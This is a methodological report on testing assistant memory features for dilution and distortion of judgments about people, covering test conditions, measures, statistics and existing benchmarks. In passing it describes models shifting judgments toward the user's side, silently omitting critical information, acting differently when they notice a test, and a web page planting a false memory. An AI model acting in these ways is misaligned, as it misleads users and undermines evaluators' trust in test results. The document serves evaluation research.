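Letting users read and edit stored memories works well against plain factual errors. A user who bought heavy metal tickets for her brother can delete the note that she likes heavy metal. Taking back an opinion in conversation can also help, as it did in Bensal and colleagues' experiment. But deleting a note may not remove everything the system inferred from it. If an assistant recorded a user as "caring" because she is a nurse, deleting her occupation could leave that invented trait in place.

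Turning memory off stops stored facts from influencing the assistant, but it also removes the record of the crisis. Asking the assistant to ignore what it knows about her is less drastic but also less reliable, since the warning in the Mem0 test removed less than half of the effect on moral questions.

User controls are weakest against distortion that the user agrees with. If a user thinks her colleague is careless, a note recording that opinion looks accurate to her, so she has no reason to delete it. She also can't easily tell which of forty true facts would affect the assistant's judgment of him. The colleague has the strongest reason to correct the record, but he can't see what her assistant has stored about him.

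## How to test a memory feature for dilution and distortion

Developers mostly test whether a memory feature remembers. OpenAI's June 2026 evaluation uses three kinds of questions to test three abilities. Some require a fact about the user, such as which underwater camera equipment she owns. Others check whether answers follow her preferences, such as whether a vegetarian gets vegetarian meal ideas. The rest have answers that change with time, such as where to get takeout tonight now that her trip to Singapore is over. The success rates below come from 爱范儿's Chinese technology report *ChatGPT这个“做梦”功能，我希望所有AI都来抄* (2026). The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* gives most of them in English.

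| Ability | Saved memories (2024) | Saved memories and early dreaming (2025) | Current dreaming (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying current | 9.4% | 52.2% | 75.1% |

These are large gains, but they don't show whether the assistant's judgments got better or worse. The recall questions reward the model for correctly using a relevant memory, so an assistant that also mentioned the user's half marathon in every answer could still get full marks. The other two parts do penalize some unwanted uses of memory, such as mentioning Stan after the user has said "don't bring up Stan again", or answering a question about takeout with a stale fact. Neither tests whether a true, current but irrelevant fact changes a judgment.

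The scores also compare three memory systems with each other, not with the same assistant without memory. An assistant could recall all forty facts about its user perfectly, and those facts could still lower its estimate of the probability that her colleague is unreliable from 80% to 60%.

### Five versions of one question

A better test would ask the same question several times and change only the text that comes before it. Suppose the user writes that her colleague has missed two deadlines and asks how likely he is to be unreliable, from 0 to 100. The same model answers in five conditions:

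- **No memory.** The model sees only her message.
- **Irrelevant memory.** It also sees forty facts about her that are no evidence about him. A few fit her side of the story, such as that she values punctuality above everything else.
- **Relevant memory.** It sees a fact that should change the answer, such as that he was covering two jobs.
- **Another user's memory.** It sees forty irrelevant facts about somebody else, none of which fits her story. The software presents them as facts about her, so the model can't tell that they aren't.
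- **Neutral text.** It sees text of the same length that isn't about a person, such as encyclopedia entries on rivers.

Four of these conditions form a ladder in which each step adds one possible cause. The estimates in the table are invented.

| Text before the question | Estimate | Change from the row above | What the change measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | | |
| Neutral text | 79 | −1 | Length |
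| Another user's memory | 71 | −8 | Dilution by irrelevant personal facts |
| Her own irrelevant memory | 75 | +4 | Distortion toward the user |

A tester who compared only the first and last rows would see a 5-point fall and miss the distortion, because dilution hides it.

The relevant memory tests whether the assistant still uses evidence. With the earlier numbers for his workload, the estimate should fall from 80 to 67. Without this condition, an assistant that ignored its memory would get a perfect result. Pulipaka and colleagues included 100 questions that require a memory for the same reason.

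The 8-point fall in the table could also be leniency toward coworkers. To find out, the tester repeats everything with a colleague who always delivers early. If memory changes the estimate by d₁ for the colleague who missed deadlines and by d₂ for the punctual one, then

movement toward the middle = (d₂ − d₁) ÷ 2

movement against both colleagues = (d₁ + d₂) ÷ 2

If the first estimate falls from 80 to 70 and the other rises from 20 to 34, the average movement toward the middle is 12 points, and the average movement against both colleagues is 2. This works best when the two cases start equally far from neutral.

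In a third version of the message, the user defends the colleague who missed the deadlines. If her stored memory raises the estimate when she accuses him and lowers it when she defends him, the model is shifting its judgment toward hers. If the memory raises the estimate both times, it makes the model harsher whichever position she takes.

The choice of comparison can change a study's conclusion. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested how memory affects advice in 100 everyday scenarios. In one condition, a user had mentioned in an unrelated chat that she gets anxious and is hopeless with numbers and forms, and the model had written its own notes on that chat. Four of five models then left out critical information 5 to 14 percentage points more often than with neutral memory. But when Cahyono compared these answers with ones that followed the same chat without the remark, the increase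 was clear for only one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Part of the effect apparently came from having had any earlier chat.

### Choosing the facts and varying their number

The facts need a pretest like the one Tetlock and Boettger ran for their description of Robert. Raters who haven't seen the test question could say whether each fact is more likely to be true of a user with an unreliable colleague, a user with a dependable one, or neither. They should then judge the facts as a set. The set should also exclude anything that bears on how reliable the user's own account is.

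Irrelevant facts are harder to find when the assistant is judging the user herself. *HEART-Bench* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave 16 models 30 memories of an invented character and asked which of four responses that character would choose. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. On a set of 176 questions, average accuracy was 42.6% with the character's memories that best suited the situation. It was 36.7% with memories chosen at random from the rest of the character's life, presumably because they revealed something about personality. It was 23.5% with another character's memories that suited the situation. So a tester can't call a memory of the user nondiagnostic just because it is about an unrelated event.

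Varying the number of facts helps to show how dilution happens. If a model averages and gives each fact a tenth of the weight it gives the missed deadlines, its estimate should fall steadily:

| Irrelevant facts | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate if the model averages | 80 | 70 | 65 | 60 | 56 |

If a model resets its answer to 50 whenever the prompt includes something irrelevant, the answer would drop with the first few facts and then stay there. The tester can keep length from affecting the result by using neutral text to bring every version to forty lines. The order of the lines should vary at random. The missed deadlines should stay in the user's message at the end, so that adding facts doesn't move them.

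### Finding the right answer

The five conditions show whether memory changes a judgment, but not whether it makes the judgment worse. The tester needs a correct answer to determine that, and each way of getting one has a weakness.

Known outcomes are the most realistic standard for testing the assistant's judgments. The assistant could predict students' grades or whether projects finished on time, using only memories from before the outcome. But outcomes depend partly on chance. Suppose 80% of the colleagues in a set of similar cases prove unreliable. An assistant that always gives an 80% chance of unreliability has an average squared error of 0.16, and one that always gives 60% has an error of 0.20. Most of the error is unavoidable, so even a large dilution adds little to it.

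Constructed cases avoid this problem. The message can state how common unreliable colleagues are and how often reliable and unreliable colleagues each miss two deadlines. If half of colleagues are unreliable and the rates are the ones used earlier, the probability that the colleague is unreliable is exactly 80%. But a strong model may calculate this and ignore everything else, which it might not do in ordinary conversation. A test should therefore also include cases described only in words. The models that Shao and colleagues tested were much less exact on such cases.

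Panels of people can judge questions that no outcome or formula can settle, such as whether a user was selfish to skip a wedding. For HEART-Bench, three researchers with experience in personality assessment compared candidate responses, and a senior professor settled their disagreements. When three experts from another team answered 176 of the questions without seeing the answer key, all three chose the key's answer on 157. However, the correct answers depend on what fits a fictional character, which is easier to agree on than what a real person is like.

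A panel judging the colleague should not see the forty facts, because they could dilute the panel's judgment too. Even without them, the panel's average estimate may be too extreme, as judgments were in Sanborn and colleagues' experiments. Panels are probably more reliable on whether a fact should raise or lower an estimate than on the exact number.

### What to measure

No single measure can distinguish all the ways in which memory could affect a judgment.

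- **The dilution index** measures lost extremity. It should use averages over many cases, because it behaves badly near the neutral point. If one estimate moves from 51 to 53, its extremity triples and the index is −2, although almost nothing has happened.
- **The signed shift** is the average change in the estimate, counted as positive when it favors the user's side. It detects distortion.
- **Accuracy** is the distance from the right answer in constructed cases, or the average squared error with known outcomes.
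- **Calibration** compares stated probabilities with what happens. If 80% of the colleagues whom the assistant rates at 60% prove unreliable, those estimates are not extreme enough, as one would expect after dilution.
- **Consistency** is how much the estimate varies when the tester repeats the question or changes the irrelevant facts.

Consistency needs some care because a model can give different answers to an identical prompt. Suppose ten users with different hobbies ask about the same colleague, five times each. Each user's answers have a standard deviation of 6 points, and the ten users' averages have a standard deviation of 5. Random variation alone would produce some difference between those averages, so the effect of the hobbies is

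√(5² − 6² ÷ 5) = 4.2 points

If irrelevant facts have no effect, this should be about zero. It can be large even when the average shift is zero, as it was for the salary recommendations that changed with the topic of an earlier chat.

It also helps to check whether the assistant can still tell people apart. Jang et al. measured something similar for stored preferences using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a suitable preference scores higher than an unsuitable one. When the assistant judges colleagues, the AUC would be the chance that an unreliable colleague gets a higher estimate than a dependable one. Moving every estimate halfway to 50 doesn't change the AUC, but erratic changes lower it.

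The tester should ask for the number in one request and a normal written answer in another. If having to write an answer worsens judgments, as it did in Jang and colleagues' experiments, a test that asks only for a number will make the product look better than it is.

The written answer can also become misleading even if the estimate stays the same. In Cahyono's test, the note "Prefers short, simple answers" raised the share of answers that missed a critical item from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 4% to 14% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Across the five models, 78% to 96% of these answers gave no sign that anything was missing. An assistant could leave out the colleague's double workload in the same way because the user likes short answers. For each case, the tester should list the evidence that a fair answer must mention.

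### How many cases

In every comparison in the ladder, the same model answers the same question with and without some text. This pairing removes much of the noise from differences between questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting paired differences with their standard errors and choosing the sample size in advance.

Suppose the tester wants to detect an average shift of 2 points on the 100-point scale, and a pilot shows that the paired differences have a standard deviation of 10. For an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the 5% significance level, the number of pairs is

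n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 10² ÷ 2² = 196

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance, which statisticians call power. Detecting a 1-point shift instead of a 2-point shift takes four times as many pairs, or 784. A tester who makes four comparisons can guard against chance findings by requiring each to meet a stricter significance level of 1.25%. Detecting a 2-point shift then takes about 280 pairs.

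With 196 pairs, the 95% interval extends about 1.4 points either side of the observed shift. If that shift is 0.5, the interval runs from −0.9 to 1.9. A developer could then say that a shift of more than 2 points is unlikely, but could not conclude that memory has no effect.

These numbers assume that the pairs are independent. As *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing models, points out, treating repeated samples as independent makes the standard error too small. Suppose the 196 pairs are really 28 scenarios with seven user profiles each, and differences within a scenario have a correlation of 0.3. The pairs are then worth

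196 ÷ [1 + (7 − 1) × 0.3] = 70 independent pairs

and the power falls from 80% to about 39%. The tester would need 79 scenarios with seven profiles each to restore it. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives a more general formula, which estimates the correlation from the data.

Repeating each question still helps because it averages out random variation between answers. If that variation accounts for 36 of the 100 units of variance, asking every question five times lowers the required number of pairs from 196 to 140, but takes more than three times as many requests.

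Testing against known outcomes takes many more cases when dilution is mild. In the example where 80% of the colleagues prove unreliable, about 125 outcomes are enough to show that an estimate of 60% is less accurate than one of 80%, but showing the same for an estimate of 75% takes about 2,000. It takes less work to test for small effects with constructed cases and save real outcomes for checking that the results hold outside the test.

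### What can go wrong

Software can read a stated number directly, but a person or a model has to assess written answers. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) reviews evidence that model judges can favor an answer because of its position, its length or its resemblance to their own writing. To guard against such biases, it balanced the order of the answers, hid which condition each came from and used two judges. Hiding the condition matters because even an irrelevant label can influence a judge. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), such labels shifted the verdicts of four judge models toward the side the label favored by 18 to 49 percentage points. The judge in *ConMem* (2026) compares answers written with and without a memory, but it isn't shown the memory or told which answer used it.

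A judge can still guess the condition if an answer mentions a half marathon, or from the answer's length. In Cahyono's most extreme condition, a web page had planted a false preference for very short answers, and Gemini's median answer shrank from 482 words to 4. The tester should therefore compare the judge with human raters separately in each condition. High overall agreement, such as the 92% that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found on 299 answers, could hide judging errors that are more common when the assistant has a memory.

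**Synthetic profiles** are tidier than real ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call their experiment a stress test, not an estimate of what happens when memory is sparse or noisy. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* built more realistic profiles from participants' own ChatGPT use, though its limitations section notes that real assistants may also draw on documents and apps. With users' consent, a developer could test real memories and swap them between users to create the fourth condition.

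Labels on synthetic material also need checking. Bhattacharjee and colleagues designed each message around one tactic, such as flattery or emotional pressure. In a sample of 210 messages, two independent model judges agreed that the intended tactic was the main one in only 23%. This would have undermined a comparison of tactics, but not their comparison of profiles, which used the same messages throughout.

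A test that includes writing memories has to use the product's own instructions, because instructions can make a memory grow. This may have happened in the pilot by Sun and colleagues, who note that only a neutral prompt that allows free deletion could show how much models accumulate by themselves.

**Models may notice a test.** A real user wouldn't write a bare list of forty facts and then ask for a number from 0 to 100, and a model that recognizes an experiment may take more care to ignore the list. Pairing doesn't solve this, because the list itself could reveal the test. The tester can use the product's real memory format, put the question in an ordinary conversation, and check whether the effect is smaller in runs where the model's written reasoning mentions a test. A model could also notice the test without mentioning it, so finding no effect in an artificial format is weak evidence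 about the product.

**Averages can hide opposite shifts.** In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment, a matching profile increased inappropriate agreement by nearly the same average amount at high stakes (6.99 points) and medium stakes (6.94). But the increase was larger at high stakes for four models, including GPT-5.2, and smaller for three others, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026), which compared three memory systems with a memoryless baseline, also found that the benefit of memory depended on the model. Testers should therefore report results separately for each model and kind of judgment, and choose these groups before seeing the data.

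### How existing tests compare

Existing experiments already contain most parts of this design, but in different combinations.

| Test | What changes | What it scores | Main gap for judgments about people |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The memory system | Correct use of relevant memories | No scores without memory |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Whether the 4 to 16 memories should affect the answer | Severity of misuse, from 1 to 5 | Selected questions on which models failed |
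| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | No profile, matching profile, another user's profile or long neutral text | Inappropriate agreement | Does not measure the strength of a judgment |
| Peng and colleagues (HEART-Bench) | Whose memories the model gets, and whether they suit the situation | Choice among four responses | Invented characters and no neutral text |
| Cahyono | One part of the memory, with irrelevant lines as a control | Missing information | Advice, not judgments of people |
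| Jain and colleagues | Nothing, a real user's conversation or profile, or an unrelated conversation | Whether the answer finds fault with the user | The user is always in the wrong |
| Fang and colleagues | No profile, or an advantaged or disadvantaged user's profile | Correct answers about emotions | Does not measure confidence |

HUSH-Bench, which tests whether assistants bring up sensitive history unasked, includes another useful control. According to *PairPref* (2026), it compares answers with and without memory, and also includes explicit invitations to use the memory. In the colleague test, the user could add "use what you know about me". If memory shifts the answer more with that sentence than without it, the difference would show how much depends on the instruction to personalize.

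Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment would need the fewest changes to test judgments about people. It already has four of the five conditions, although its neutral text is 32,000 tokens long and its profiles are only a paragraph. Adapting it would mean shortening the neutral text to the length of the profiles, adding memories that ought to change the answer, and asking for a probability about both the colleague who missed deadlines and the one who never misses them.
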